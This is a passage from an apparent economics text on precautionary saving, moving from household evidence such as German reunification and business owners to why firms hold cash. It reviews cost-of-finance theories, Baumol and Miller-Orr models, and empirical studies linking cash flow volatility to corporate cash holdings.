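The last two rows correct for particular problems. A business is a poor reserve against its own failure, so a cautious owner should keep some savings elsewhere. Owners may also report less income than they have, either to evade tax or because they legally leave money in the firm, which makes their wealth look high for their income. Their spending on food is harder to distort in this way. When Hurst and colleagues removed the top fifth of earners but kept the remaining business owners, the estimate was still 40 percent, so wealth in general does not explain the pattern.

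Hurst and colleagues also used a more direct method. Since 1995 the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large American survey of household wealth, has asked people how much they think they need in savings for emergencies and other unexpected events. For households under 50, the answers came to about 7 percent of net worth, with 10 percent for households without a business and 4 percent for business owners. Hurst and colleagues treat these answers as an upper limit on saving against income risk, because the question covers every kind of emergency.

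Their case against the 50 percent figure is strong, but their results do not show that precaution is trivial. The estimate for households without a business is imprecise, ranging from −40 to 12 percent. Also, the emergency savings people say they need are small mainly relative to total wealth, much of which is in houses. Across American households of all ages, these savings come to about 8 percent of net worth but 20 percent of financial wealth. Precaution may therefore explain a much larger share of people's easily accessible savings than of their total wealth.

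### Why the answers range so widely

The estimates disagree partly because they assume different reductions in income risk. When Hurst and colleagues analysed all their households together, the precautionary share was 47 percent if risk was reduced to zero, but 25 percent if it was reduced only to the level of the safest occupation.

Calculations from theory vary just as much. *Precautionary Saving over the Lifecycle* finds that precaution adds 5 to 6 percent to total wealth in a model where people learn their later earning power only in midlife. Other models have put the share near half. Jonathan Skinner's 1988 work is cited for both high and modest estimates. Ventura and Horioka cite it for the claim that precaution accounts for 56 percent of American household saving, while Hurst and colleagues list it among the studies with modest results. By their account, the high figure comes from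 a theoretical model and the modest one from data on what households saved.

Studies that measure risk by the chance of unemployment have another problem, because a higher chance of unemployment also lowers expected income. Even the quadratic saver puts money aside against that loss, so a study that counts this saving as a response to uncertainty will overstate precautionary saving.

Ventura and Horioka suggest that the results differ because people can trade other assets as well as save. This seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, since few workers can sell claims on their future income at a fair price.

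Estimates also depend heavily on whose view of the risk the researcher uses. An economist who works from past incomes may count a planned year of part-time work as a shock. Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese avoided this in 1992 by using a survey that asked Italian households how uncertain they were about their own future earnings. Studies of this type, including theirs, generally attribute 2 to 8 percent of household wealth to precaution. Hurst and colleagues think business owners may also explain some of the difference between countries, since owners elsewhere may be less wealthy than American ones.

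*Subjective Uncertainty and the Marginal Propensity to Consume* (Koşar and Melcangi, 2025) found only a weak correlation between how unsure American households felt about their earnings and how much wealth they had. In the standard model, households that feel less sure of their earnings build up much more wealth. The data came from a monthly survey of about 1,300 household heads from 2015 to 2023. Workers showed how unsure they felt by dividing 100 percentage points among ten possible ranges for their earnings growth over the next year.

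Respondents to the same survey also said how much of an unexpected sum they would spend. The model predicts that uncertain households will spend less of it, because they should already have large reserves and little need to change their plans. But the share that people said they would spend rose with their uncertainty, except among the most uncertain, where it fell.

The earnings question covered only what workers expected to earn if they kept the same job and hours, so it left out job loss, the risk that buffer-stock savers fear most. Koşar and Melcangi therefore repeated the spending analysis using each worker's own estimate of the chance of losing their job, and found a similar pattern. They also found that the standard model could match the survey more closely if it allowed for people making mistakes in working out the best plan. If people do make such mistakes, the theory may be a better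 guide to how much they should save than to how much they actually save.

### Cautious people in safe jobs

All these comparisons assume that people in risky and safe jobs are otherwise alike, but cautious people may choose safe jobs. Suppose a cautious worker would hold $4,000 in savings in a safe job and $12,000 in a risky one, while a carefree worker would hold $1,000 in a safe job and $4,000 in a risky one. If the cautious worker takes the safe job and the carefree worker takes the risky one, each holds $4,000. An economist comparing the two jobs would find no precautionary saving, even though both workers save more when their income is risky. If jobs were assigned at random, average savings would be $2,500 in safe jobs and $8,000 in risky ones.

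This selection problem makes precautionary saving look smaller than it is, whereas including business owners makes it look larger. Hurst and colleagues tried to correct for selection by predicting a household's income risk from measures such as local unemployment and union membership instead of occupation and industry. If job choice had been hiding precautionary saving, the estimate should have risen, but it fell from about half of wealth to a quarter. This is only weak evidence against the selection problem, because the new measures predicted income risk less well and the sample still included business owners, whom the occupation categories may have helped to identify.

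German reunification came closer to assigning jobs by chance. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection*, compared civil servants, whose incomes are unusually secure, with other workers. West Germans had chosen between these careers knowing how much safer the civil service was. East Germans had chosen their occupations under communism, when employment was secure almost everywhere. After 1990, some had safe incomes and others risky ones, for reasons that had little to do with how cautious they were.

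If cautious people choose safe jobs, the effect of income risk on wealth should therefore be clearer in the east than in the west. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln concluded that this sorting was economically important and that studies that ignore it can seriously underestimate precautionary saving. They also found that sorting lowers total precautionary wealth in the economy, because the people who would save most against a risky income are the most likely to avoid one.

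The low American estimates for employees probably understate how much a typical person would save against a risk she could not avoid. They may still be about right for how much precautionary wealth employees actually hold, since people who avoid risk need less in reserve. For households under 50, the evidence supports a precautionary share of about a tenth of wealth better than a share of half.

Reunification also left East German households suddenly needing larger reserves. Fuchs-Schündeln (2008), in *The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification*, found that East Germans afterwards saved a larger share of their income than West Germans. The gap was widest for those who had been oldest in 1990, and it narrowed over time in every age group. A model of lifetime saving reproduced all three patterns, and precautionary saving was an essential part of it. Savers who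 start below their target should save a lot at first and then less, although people catching up on retirement savings would show some of the same pattern.

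## Why would a firm that is indifferent to risk hold cash against it?

A household saves as a precaution because a lean year would hurt it. A large public company usually has many shareholders, each owning a small part of it alongside other investments. A bad year at one company barely affects them, so they mostly want its managers to maximise average profit, which makes the company close to risk-neutral. Whether it still needs a reserve depends on what it must pay to raise money.

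### When a reserve is worth nothing

In the 1950s, the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in a well-functioning capital market, a firm's value depends on the investments it makes and not on how it pays for them. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a project that will bring in 130. If it has the cash, it gains 30. If it has none, it can raise the 100 by selling investors a fairly priced claim on the future 130 and still gain 30, so having the cash makes no difference. If idle cash also loses a little value each year, the firm does best to pay it all out to its owners.

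Bolton, Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, call a firm financially constrained if an extra dollar of cash is worth more than a dollar to it. The dollar is worth more because it lets the firm avoid expensive borrowing or make an investment it would otherwise have to skip. For a firm that can raise money freely, an extra dollar is worth exactly one dollar.

### Why outside money costs more

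Froot, Scharfstein and Stein's theory of corporate caution in *Risk Management* (1992) departs from Modigliani and Miller on one point, that outside money costs a firm more than its own. Their later article, *A Framework for Risk Management* (1994), explains the extra cost. Investors can't tell exactly what a company is worth, and they know that its managers prefer to sell new shares when the market overvalues them. Share prices therefore fall by about 3 percent, on average, when a company issues shares. Lenders have less trouble valuing a loan, but they hesitate to lend to a company that already has large debts, since it might use the new money to repay the old loans. Companies therefore tend to use their own earnings first, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort.

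*Corporate Liquidity Management* (Almeida, Campello and colleagues, 2013) uses a model with a different obstacle. Suppose a half-finished project needs another 50 and will then be worth 120. The managers will work hard only if they keep a large share of the proceeds, so outside investors can count on getting just 30. Nobody will lend the firm more than that, even though spending 50 to get 120 is worthwhile. The firm can finish the project only if it already has the other 20.

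Froot and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an imaginary drug company, Omega Drug. Depending on exchange rates, its cash flow next year will be $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, with equal odds. It cannot borrow and does not want to sell shares. Spending $200 million on research would bring in $290 million, while spending $100 million would bring in $160 million. In the bad year, the company loses $130 million of future income because it is $100 million short. In the good year, it has $100 million left over, which is worth just $100 million. If it trades currencies so that it always has $200 million, it gains $130 million in the bad year and gives up $100 million in the good one. Averaged over the three outcomes, that is a gain of $10 million.

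Omega benefits from holding cash even if nobody there dislikes risk. An extra dollar is worth more to the company when it is short of cash, just as an extra dollar is worth more to a risk-averse person when she is poor. The cost of outside finance gives the company a reason to act cautiously that it would not have if it could borrow freely.

### How much cash should the firm hold?

Suppose a firm has spare cash today, which it can pay out to its owners or keep for next year. Next year it will start a project that costs 100, and its cash flow will be either 60 or 140, at even odds. It can cover any shortfall with outside money at a premium of 25 percent, so raising 40 would cost an extra 10. The project is worth doing even with that premium. Holding idle cash costs 5 percent a year.

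A unit of cash saves the firm 25 percent if the firm runs short and nothing otherwise, which averages 12.5 percent. That is more than the 5 percent carrying cost, so the firm holds 40. It has no use for a 41st unit because 40 covers the whole shortfall. Holding 40 costs the firm 2 and saves it an average of 5 in premiums, leaving it 3 better off.

| Next year's cash flow | Premium on outside money | Average saving per unit held | Carrying cost | Cash held |
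|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 140 | 25% | 12.5% | 5% | 40 |
| 20 or 180 | 25% | 12.5% | 5% | 80 |
| 100 for certain | 25% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 60 or 140 | 8% | 4% | 5% | 0 |

The general rule is to keep adding to the reserve as long as

chance of still being short × premium > carrying cost

In *The Corporate Propensity to Save*, Riddick and Whited (2007) derive a similar rule for a risk-neutral firm that operates for many years. In their model, the carrying cost is the tax on the interest that cash earns. The firm saves until this tax outweighs the expected reduction in the future cost of issuing shares.

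The rule limits how much cash the firm should hold. Each unit added to the reserve makes a remaining shortfall less likely, so at some point another unit is no longer worth its carrying cost. With a 25 percent premium and a 5 percent carrying cost, that happens when the chance of still being short falls to 5/25, or 20 percent. If the firm's cash flow follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, it should hold about 34 and would still need outside money one year in five. If the standard deviation doubles to 80, the reserve doubles to about 67. More volatility raises the limit in this case, but a firm with more cash than that still does better to pay out the excess.

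The ceiling also depends on how much the firm wants to invest. In the model used by Almeida and colleagues, a firm needs twice as much cash if its project is twice as large. But a firm with no further worthwhile investments to protect has no reason to keep accumulating cash.

In the last row of the table, where the premium is only 8 percent, the firm would hold no cash even if volatility were greater. Moving the two outcomes further apart would make the possible shortfall larger, but the chance of a shortfall would remain one half, so a unit of cash would still save only 4 percent on average.

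### Cash for everyday payments

Some older theories explain why firms hold cash without assuming that they have any trouble raising it. In a 1952 model by the economist William Baumol, a firm keeps its savings in interest-bearing securities and pays a fixed fee each time it sells some to cover its bills. Selling often costs a lot in fees, and selling rarely leaves a lot of money earning nothing. The cheapest amount to sell each time is

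√(2 × fee × yearly spending ÷ interest rate)

A firm that spends $1 million a year, pays $50 each time it sells securities and could earn 4 percent on them should sell $50,000 worth at a time, 20 times a year. It then pays $1,000 a year in fees and loses $1,000 in interest on an average cash balance of $25,000. If its spending quadruples, that average balance only doubles. The firm holds none of this cash as a precaution, because nothing in the model is uncertain.

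Merton Miller and Daniel Orr added uncertainty in 1966. In their model, a firm's bank balance rises and falls at random as customers pay and bills arrive. The managers choose a lower limit, and the model gives an upper limit and a return point between the two. The firm does nothing while its balance stays within the limits. When the balance reaches the upper limit, the firm buys enough securities to bring it back down to the return point. When the balance reaches the lower limit, the firm sells enough to bring it back up. The best return point is above the lower limit by

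∛(3 × fee × daily variance ÷ (4 × daily interest rate))

and the upper limit is three times as far above the lower limit.

If the lower limit is zero, the fee is $50, interest is 0.01 percent a day and daily changes in the balance have a standard deviation of $3,000, the return point is $15,000 and the upper limit is $45,000. The balance averages $20,000. If the daily changes become eight times as large, these three amounts become four times as large, so the average balance rises with volatility, but less than proportionally.

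Boileau and Moyen (2009), in *Corporate Cash Savings*, cite "ample empirical evidence" for this transaction motive. But standard models of it explain only how a firm divides its liquid assets between a bank account and securities. The cash ratio counts both, so it stays the same when a firm moves money from one to the other. To explain why a firm owns securities instead of machines, economists need another factor, such as the premium on outside finance.

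### Do constrained firms save more of what they earn?

If costly finance makes firms hold cash, firms that have trouble raising money should save part of any extra income, while firms that can raise it easily don't need to. Heitor Almeida, Murillo Campello and Michael Weisbach developed this test in a 2004 article. In their theory, a constrained firm cannot afford all its good projects, so it divides an extra dollar between investing now and saving to invest later.

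The economists tested the prediction on American manufacturers from 1971 to 2000. They identified constrained firms in five ways, including small size and the lack of a bond rating. By four of the measures, constrained firms saved about 5 or 6 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow, while the estimates for unconstrained firms ranged from −1 to 2 cents, none clearly different from zero. The fifth measure, an index that often disagreed with the others about which firms were constrained, did not show this pattern. An earlier version, *Corporate Demand for Liquidity* (Almeida, Campello and Weisbach, 2002), also found that constrained firms saved a larger share of their cash flow during recessions, when outside money is usually harder to get.

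Almeida, Campello and Weisbach (2021), in *The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash*, extended the data to 2019 and used six measures of constraint. Constrained firms saved between 3 and 7 cents per dollar, and the estimates for unconstrained firms were again close to zero. The two groups differed clearly on every measure except low payouts to shareholders. When they calculated the changes in cash and cash flow differently, to answer a technical criticism, constrained firms saved 14 to 24 cents and unconstrained firms 5 to 10 cents. The evidence for a gap between the groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for the original prediction that unconstrained firms save nothing.

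Riddick and Whited challenged both the theory and the estimates. In the 2004 model, equipment wears out completely after one period, so a firm can carry resources forward only as cash, but real equipment lasts for years. A rise in cash flow is also often a sign that the firm has become more productive, which makes new equipment a better investment. Such a firm may spend its extra cash flow and some of its reserve. In bad times, when new equipment would earn little, it rebuilds the reserve. Among firms with equally good prospects, those with higher cash flow should then save less.

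Economists compare firms with equally good prospects by using Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's assets divided by what the assets would cost to replace. The available data measure q poorly. Because cash flow tends to be high when prospects are good, some of the effect of prospects can then look like an effect of cash flow. Riddick and Whited studied firms in the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. Ordinary estimates suggested that firms in all six countries saved part of their extra cash flow. After a correction for errors in q, the estimates turned negative in all six.

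Almeida and colleagues replied in 2021 with two other corrections, both based on earlier values of q. Constrained firms still saved 4 to 11 cents per dollar, while most estimates for unconstrained firms were indistinguishable from zero. The sign of the effect therefore depends on which correction one trusts.

Both sides agree that costly finance makes firms hold more cash, but they disagree about how those holdings change when income rises. Riddick and Whited make a good case that saving out of cash flow is a poor measure of how financially constrained a firm is. Their model predicted that constrained firms would run down their reserves more sharply when cash flow rose, but the data contradicted this. They attribute the mismatch to constrained firms' volatile incomes, which give those firms less reason to treat one good year as a sign of better prospects.

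### Why the kind of volatility matters

The premium on outside finance matters only when a firm has less money than it wants to spend. Volatile cash flow therefore creates little need for a reserve if the firm wants to invest less whenever it earns less. Froot and colleagues show this with a second imaginary company, Omega Oil. Its cash flow is also $100 million, $200 million or $300 million, depending on the price of oil. But drilling is less attractive when oil is cheap, so the company wants to invest $150 million, $200 million or $250 million respectively. Its largest shortfall is $50 million, half of Omega Drug's.

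The same point applies to the firm with the 25 percent premium and the 5 percent carrying cost.

| Cash flow in the two equally likely outcomes | Desired investment in the same outcomes | Largest shortfall | Cash held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 140 | 100 or 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 or 140 | 60 or 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 or 140 | 140 or 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 or 100 | 60 or 140 | 40 | 40 |

The first three firms have equally volatile cash flows but hold quite different reserves. The fourth has a perfectly steady cash flow and still holds 40, because it doesn't know how much it will want to invest.

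*What Drives Corporate Savings* (Chen, Giroud and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why standard models predict much less cash than companies hold. Its model has two kinds of shock. A persistent shock, such as a factory becoming permanently less efficient, changes a firm's productivity for some time, and the firm sees the change before it decides how much to invest. A contemporaneous shock, such as a storm that costs the factory a week's sales, changes this period's cash flow after the firm has made its investment decision, and has no lasting effect.

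When all shocks are persistent, firms have almost no need for cash. A firm with high productivity wants to invest a lot and earns enough to pay for it, while a firm with low productivity earns little but also wants to invest little. Because a firm knows its income before it commits to an investment, it can always choose one it can afford. With contemporaneous shocks, however, a firm can commit to an investment and then find that the money hasn't come in.

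Chen and colleagues fitted two versions of the model to data on American public companies from 2010 to 2021. In both, issuing shares costs 9 percent of the amount raised plus a fixed fee, and holding cash costs 1 percent a year.

| | Average cash ratio | Shares issued each year, relative to assets |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 20.98% | 8.92% |
| Model with both kinds of shock | 20.53% | 9.13% |
| Model with persistent shocks only | 0.00% | 0.00% |

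Without contemporaneous shocks, firms invest almost exactly as they would if outside money were free, because they almost never need any. The main result, that firms save only when they face contemporaneous shocks, still holds when they can borrow as well as issue shares.

The close match in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose the size of the contemporaneous shocks, along with three other numbers, to fit data that included the cash ratio. The stronger finding is that firms hold no cash in the version without contemporaneous shocks. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs costly finance, persistent shocks and contemporaneous shocks to produce realistic cash holdings. The case for persistent shocks is mainly that they make earnings and investment realistic. When Chen and colleagues vary the volatility of those shocks, the average cash ratio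 stays between about 18 and 24 percent.

More uncertainty can even reduce the reserve a firm should hold. Suppose a firm is certain to have a cash flow of 80, needs 100, and faces an 8 percent premium and a 5 percent carrying cost. It should hold 20, because each unit saves 8 percent and costs 5 percent to carry. If its cash flow is instead either 60 or 100 with equal probability, it needs the reserve only half the time. Each unit then saves 4 percent on average, which is less than the carrying cost, so the firm should hold nothing.

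*Precautionary Saving in a Financially Constrained Firm* (Abel and Panageas, 2023) finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that cannot raise any outside money. Making the firm's cash flow more variable without changing its average can lower the amount of cash it aims to hold, and the average effect across all the parameter values the model allows is zero. The paper suggests that firms with volatile cash flow nevertheless appear to hold more cash because those that run out close and disappear from the data.

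### Prudence and the need for ready money

Boileau and Moyen separate two ways risk could make a firm hold cash, one of which they call the precautionary motive. In their model, a firm can pay small amounts to shareholders with little tax by buying back shares, but larger payments incur the full dividend tax. Raising money from shareholders becomes more expensive as the amount grows. Each extra dollar of payout is therefore worth less than the one before, and its value falls steeply at first and then more gently. That gives the firm's objective a positive third derivative, so the firm saves against future risk much as a prudent household would.

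The other is the liquidity motive. At the start of each year, the firm learns its revenue and commits to an investment, a dividend and a level of debt. It learns its expenses later, when it can no longer change those decisions, and it can pay unexpected bills only with cash. If expenses could be up to 10 higher than planned, it must set aside at least 10 in cash, ignoring taxes.

Both motives make riskier firms hold more cash, but they imply different explanations for why the average American firm's cash ratio roughly doubled between 1971 and 2006. Boileau and Moyen found that both motives mattered from 1971 to 1982, but that from 1995 to 2006 the liquidity motive accounted for most of the cash and the precautionary motive for very little. In the published version, *Corporate Cash Holdings and Credit Line Usage* (Boileau and Moyen, 2016), they again found no sign that firms had become more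 prudent. They attributed the increase to greater risk, which raised firms' need for ready money, and to a fall in the cost of holding it.

The 2009 result depends partly on the strict assumption that the firm must be able to pay its worst possible bill, however unlikely that bill is and however high the carrying cost. In the holding rule, this makes the premium on emergency money infinite. Many real firms can pay a supplier late or draw on a bank loan, so the model probably overstates how much cash they need for surprise bills.

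Both motives also come from the firm's circumstances. Even the "prudent" firm is prudent only because of how its payouts are taxed and because raising money from shareholders is expensive. If each of these costs were the same for every dollar, the firm would no longer be prudent.

### Alternatives to holding cash

A firm could try to prepare for a shortfall by borrowing less today so that it can borrow more later. Almeida and colleagues' 2013 survey explains why this often fails. Lenders offer only what they expect to get back, which is less when the firm is in trouble. The half-finished project that needs 50 can raise only 30, even if the firm has no other debt. The firm's unused borrowing capacity is greatest in good years, when it doesn't need the money, while cash is available in good years and bad.

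A credit line solves this problem by fixing the terms in advance. The firm pays a bank a regular fee, and the bank promises to lend up to a set amount on request. Suppose the project has a one-in-five chance of needing the extra 50. If it does, the bank lends 50, gets back 30 and loses 20. The bank breaks even if it collects a fee of 5 in each of the four cases out of five when the firm doesn't need the loan. The firm can now finish the project without keeping 20 idle. Pérez Orive and Ippolito, in *Credit Lines*, found that many American public companies have credit lines, and that their unused credit is of the same order of magnitude as their cash. A company's cash ratio can therefore greatly understate the money it can get in an emergency.

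Most credit lines come with conditions, for example on the firm's profits, and a bank can restrict the loan if the firm breaks them. Amir Sufi found in 2009 that firms usually break these conditions after their profits fall, which is when they are most likely to need the money. According to the survey, banks were fairly lenient in the 2008–2009 financial crisis and renegotiated most broken agreements. Still, a firm that often runs short has more to lose from a refusal, so it has more reason to hold cash.

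Banks may also be unable to pay if too many firms need money at once, because they cover their losses on firms in trouble with income from healthy ones. In the example, each firm in trouble costs the banks 20, and each healthy firm can provide at most 30. If half of all firms suffer the same shock and one in five of the others is in trouble for its own reasons, 60 percent of firms need help and the banks can only just provide it. If more firms share the shock, the banks can't provide all the credit they promised. Credit lines therefore suit risks that affect one firm at a time, while firms exposed to a general downturn need some cash or government debt of their own. Central Banking's *Credit lines can amplify stress* reports research by Viral Acharya, Maximilian Jager and Sascha Steffen, who found that firms' borrowing on credit lines tends to double in periods of stress.

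Hedging lets a firm move money from good outcomes to bad ones. The firm with a cash flow of 60 or 140 could sign a contract that pays it 40 in the bad outcome and costs it 40 in the good one. It would then always have 100 and would save the 2 that its reserve costs to carry. But it can buy such contracts only for risks that other people trade, such as exchange rates and oil prices. Some contracts also require the firm to pay whenever prices move against it, even if it will make the money back later, so it may need a cash reserve to keep its hedge in place.

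Insurance similarly protects a firm against certain losses that affect it alone, such as a fire. Insurers are unlikely to cover poor profits in general, because managers would then have little reason to make a profit. The risks that remain after a firm has hedged and insured what it can are therefore often the ones its managers can influence, and the firm has to meet any losses from them with cash or credit.

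Finally, the firm can postpone its investment. If waiting a year costs 3, the firm will wait in the bad outcome instead of paying a premium of 10. A reserve of 40 would then cost 2 and save only 1.5 on average, so the firm should hold nothing. The reserve is worthwhile only if waiting costs more than 4. Firms do cut capital spending when money is short, by about 35 cents for each dollar of lost cash flow in one study that Froot and colleagues cite. *Embracing Risk* (Babenko and Tserlukevich, 2016) argues that this flexibility also weakens the case for hedging, since a firm can abandon an investment that turns out badly and expand one that turns out well.

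A firm loses most by waiting when its best opportunities come at bad times for its whole industry. Froot and colleagues give the example of an American camera maker that, like its competitors, plans to build a factory in Germany. If the dollar falls, building there becomes more expensive for all of them. Competitors that haven't prepared may be unable to build, which leaves more of the market to a company that still has the money.

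## Do firms with more volatile cash flows hold more cash?

A firm that pays a premium for outside money should hold more cash if its cash flow often falls short of what it wants to invest. Economists look for this pattern in tens of thousands of listed companies' annual balance sheets, and they find that firms in riskier industries do hold more cash. But the size of the difference depends a lot on which firms they compare, and the link sometimes reverses when they follow the same firms over time.

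### American firms from 1971 to 1994

*The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* (Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues, 1999) covers 87,117 firm-years of listed American companies, where a firm-year is one company's accounts for one year. It excludes financial firms and utilities because regulators can affect how much cash these firms hold. It measures each firm's cash and marketable securities as a share of its other assets, which gives a slightly higher figure than the cash ratio. The average was 17 percent, but the median was 6.5 percent, because a minority of firms held a great deal of cash.

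Their main measure of risk is an industry average. For each firm, they calculated the standard deviation of cash flow, relative to assets, over as many of the previous 20 years as the data allowed, then averaged these figures across the industry. The average is an imprecise measure of any one firm's risk, but one firm's decisions can't change it much.

The table shows what they found when they sorted firms into four equal groups by how much cash they held.

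| Group of firms | Average cash, relative to other assets | Average industry risk |
|---|---|---|
| Least cash | 1.3% | 11.1% |
| Second group | 4.3% | 11.5% |
| Third group | 11.4% | 12.1% |
| Most cash | 50.8% | 13.6% |

Risk rises from each group to the next, as the theory predicts. But the firms in the last group held almost 40 times as much cash relative to their size as those in the first, though their industries were less than a quarter riskier. Industry averages hide some of the differences in risk between firms, but most of the gap in cash probably has other causes.

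Opler and colleagues then used regressions to estimate how cash varies with risk among firms alike in size, debt, research spending and other measured characteristics. Industry risk was below 5.6 percent for a quarter of their firm-years and above 16.8 percent for another quarter. The last column below shows the difference in cash that each coefficient implies between those two levels of risk.

| How the regression compares firms | Coefficient on industry risk | Difference in cash |
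|---|---|---|
| With other firms in the same year, averaged over 24 years | 0.45 | +5% |
| All firm-years together, allowing for differences between years | 1.16 | +14% |
| The same, also allowing for lasting differences between industries | 1.02 | +12% |
| Long-run averages of 1,048 firms with complete records | 1.05 | +13% |
| Each firm with itself at other times | −0.89 | −9% |

These are percentages of the firm's cash, not of its assets. By the first four estimates, a firm with the median cash ratio of 6.5 percent would have a ratio between 6.8 and 7.4 percent if its industry were in the riskier position. Debt makes a much larger difference. In the first regression, a firm at the 75th percentile of debt held less than half as much cash as an otherwise similar firm at the 25th percentile.

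Firms choose their debt and their cash together, so a regression that holds debt constant might hide part of the effect of risk. When Opler and colleagues left debt, investment and dividends out of the regression, the four positive estimates grew to between 11 and 21 percent, while the negative one hardly changed.

That last estimate comes from a regression with firm fixed effects, which compares each firm only with itself over time. Firms held less cash when their industry was riskier than usual. One possible reason is that the risk measure is calculated from the previous 20 years, so it rises after bad years, and bad years also use up reserves.

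Another possible reason is that firms enter and leave an industry. The third regression in the table compares each industry with itself over time, and the link is positive. If an industry's average cash rises with its risk while the cash of its existing firms does not, the extra cash probably came with new firms.

For 1994 only, Opler and colleagues could also measure the risk of 2,400 individual firms. A firm whose own cash flow had a standard deviation 10 points higher held about 5 percent more cash. Among firms with the same risk of their own, those in an industry 10 points riskier held about 13 percent more. The industry effect may be larger because industry averages measure risk more accurately than one firm's short record, or because industries differ in ways the regression missed.

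If hedging replaces a cash reserve, firms that hedge should hold less cash. Opler and colleagues found no sign of this among 216 large companies. Those with derivatives covering more than a tenth of their assets held about a third more cash than the others, though that estimate is imprecise. Perhaps the companies that a shortfall would hurt most both hedge and hold extra cash.

The data also show that firms limit how much cash they hold. Among the 1,048 firms with complete records, those above or below an estimated target closed between 21 and 33 percent of the gap in the following year. This fits the theory that a cash reserve has a best size. But cash also rose and fell with the money left over after each year's spending, which predicted the changes about as well as the targets did. When firms lost a large cash surplus, it was mainly because they had used it to cover operating losses.

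### The rise after 1980

Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, set out to explain a large change. In their 117,438 firm-years, the average cash ratio of American industrial firms rose from 10.5 percent in 1980 to 23.2 percent in 2006. By then the average firm could have repaid all its debts with its cash. (The average counts a small firm as much as a giant one, so it does not mean that 23 percent of all corporate assets were in cash.)

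If riskier cash flows caused the increase, cash should have grown most in the industries where risk grew most, and it did. Cash ratios grew by less than 50 percent in the industries where risk rose least and by almost 300 percent in those where it rose most. At those rates, a cash ratio of 8 percent would have risen to less than 12 percent in the first group and almost 32 percent in the second.

This comparison makes volatility look very powerful, but other things were changing in the same industries. To separate them, Bates and colleagues used a regression in which the coefficient on volatility was 0.230. A firm with volatility 10 points higher thus had a cash ratio 2.3 points higher, if the two firms were otherwise alike. Average volatility rose from 7.0 to 16.3 percent, so its contribution to the cash ratio went from

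0.230 × 7.0 = 1.6 points

to

0.230 × 16.3 = 3.7 points

Higher cash flow volatility predicts an increase in cash holdings of about 2 points, a little over a quarter of the 7.2 points predicted by the changes in all the characteristics measured. If the regression is right, volatility is an important cause, but a smaller one than the fall in inventories (the goods a firm has in stock) and receivables (the money its customers owe it).

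Inventories and receivables can partly replace cash, because a firm that runs short can sell its goods or press its customers to pay. A good part of the rise in corporate cash was therefore a change in which assets firms held, and need not mean that firms became richer.

Bates and colleagues also tested whether cash holdings rose because managers were hoarding more cash for their own benefit. If so, cash should have grown most at companies whose rules make managers hard to remove. Investors should also have come to value a dollar of company cash less, because they expected managers to waste more of it. Bates and colleagues found no consistent evidence that conflicts between managers and shareholders contributed to the rise. These tests concern only the increase, so self-interested managers could still explain some of the cash firms held all along.

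The average seems to have stayed high since then. The latest comparable figure among these studies is about 21 percent for 2010 to 2021, from the data Chen and colleagues used to fit their model of corporate saving, although their sample of firms differed. Nair (2026), in *The Effect of Corporate Cash Accumulation on Monetary Policy Transmission*, describes the liquid holdings of American non-financial companies as high and still rising. He also finds that firms with larger holdings cut investment less when interest rates rise, as one would expect if the cash protects them from costly outside finance.

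### How firm is the estimate?

The figure of 2 points depends on the coefficient of 0.230, and other versions of the regression give quite different coefficients. The last column below multiplies each one by the same 9.3-point rise in volatility. (The volatility of individual firms may have risen by more or less than this, so the column is only a rough guide to how much the choice matters.)

| Version of the regression | Coefficient on volatility | Implied rise in the cash ratio |
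|---|---|---|
| Used in the calculation above | 0.230 | 2.1 points |
| Risk measured by industry | 0.370 | 3.4 points |
| Risk measured firm by firm | 0.10 | 0.9 points |
| Established firms, with firm fixed effects | 0.09 | 0.8 points |
| All firms, with firm and year effects | Negative | A fall |

Measuring risk by firm instead of by industry cuts the estimate by almost three-quarters. Some of the drop is expected because the firm-level measure is noisier, and random errors in measuring a cause make its effect look smaller. But the industry-level estimate might also be too high. Software and drug companies, for example, have more in common than volatile cash flow, and a regression may attribute the effect of something else they share to volatility.

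The reversal in the last row repeats what Opler and colleagues found in earlier data, so it is hard to dismiss as chance. Established firms do not show it, so young firms are the likely source. A company that has just gone public often has a large pile of cash, which it spends over several years of losses while the record of its volatility builds up. If that is the explanation, the negative coefficient reflects the life cycle of new companies and is weak evidence of how a mature firm reacts to risk. The best estimate for mature firms is still positive, but it is small. A 10-point rise in volatility, which is a very large change, would add about 1 point to the cash ratio.

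### What else could produce the link?

Even a reliable positive estimate would not prove that volatility makes firms save. Causation may run the other way, since a company with plenty of cash can afford to take on projects with uncertain returns. Or some other characteristic of a company might cause both. A drug company with a few promising compounds has an erratic income, and it would also have trouble borrowing against research that nobody else could use, which gives it a separate reason to hold cash.

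A third possibility, raised by Abel and Panageas, is that volatile firms with little cash close and drop out of the data. Imagine 100 steady firms and 100 volatile ones. In each group, half the firms hold 10 in cash and half hold 30, for reasons unrelated to risk. All the steady firms survive, but half of the volatile firms with only 10 run out of money and close. The steady firms still hold 20 on average, while the surviving volatile firms average 23.3, even though none of them has added to its reserve.

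Opler and colleagues included companies that later failed, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Failed companies drop out of the data when they close, so the data still includes too few low-cash, high-risk firms in every later year.

Some of the errors make the effect look smaller than it is. A volatile firm that has just had a bad year may have spent the reserve it built for such years, so its accounts understate how much cash it normally holds. We can't tell from the raw correlation which of these errors is larger.

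### Firms that have trouble raising money

A sharper test is whether volatility increases cash holdings mainly at firms that have trouble raising money, as it should if firms hold cash because finance is costly.

*Corporate precautionary cash holdings* (Han and Qiu, 2007) models a constrained firm that has to divide its money between investing now and investing later, which puts it in much the same position as the two-period saver. If each extra dollar of investment brings in less than the one before, following the same curve as log utility, then a firm with $100 now and either $50 or $150 later should save $11.24, the same amount as the saver. The shape of the firm's investment returns gives it a reason to save, as prudence does for the household.

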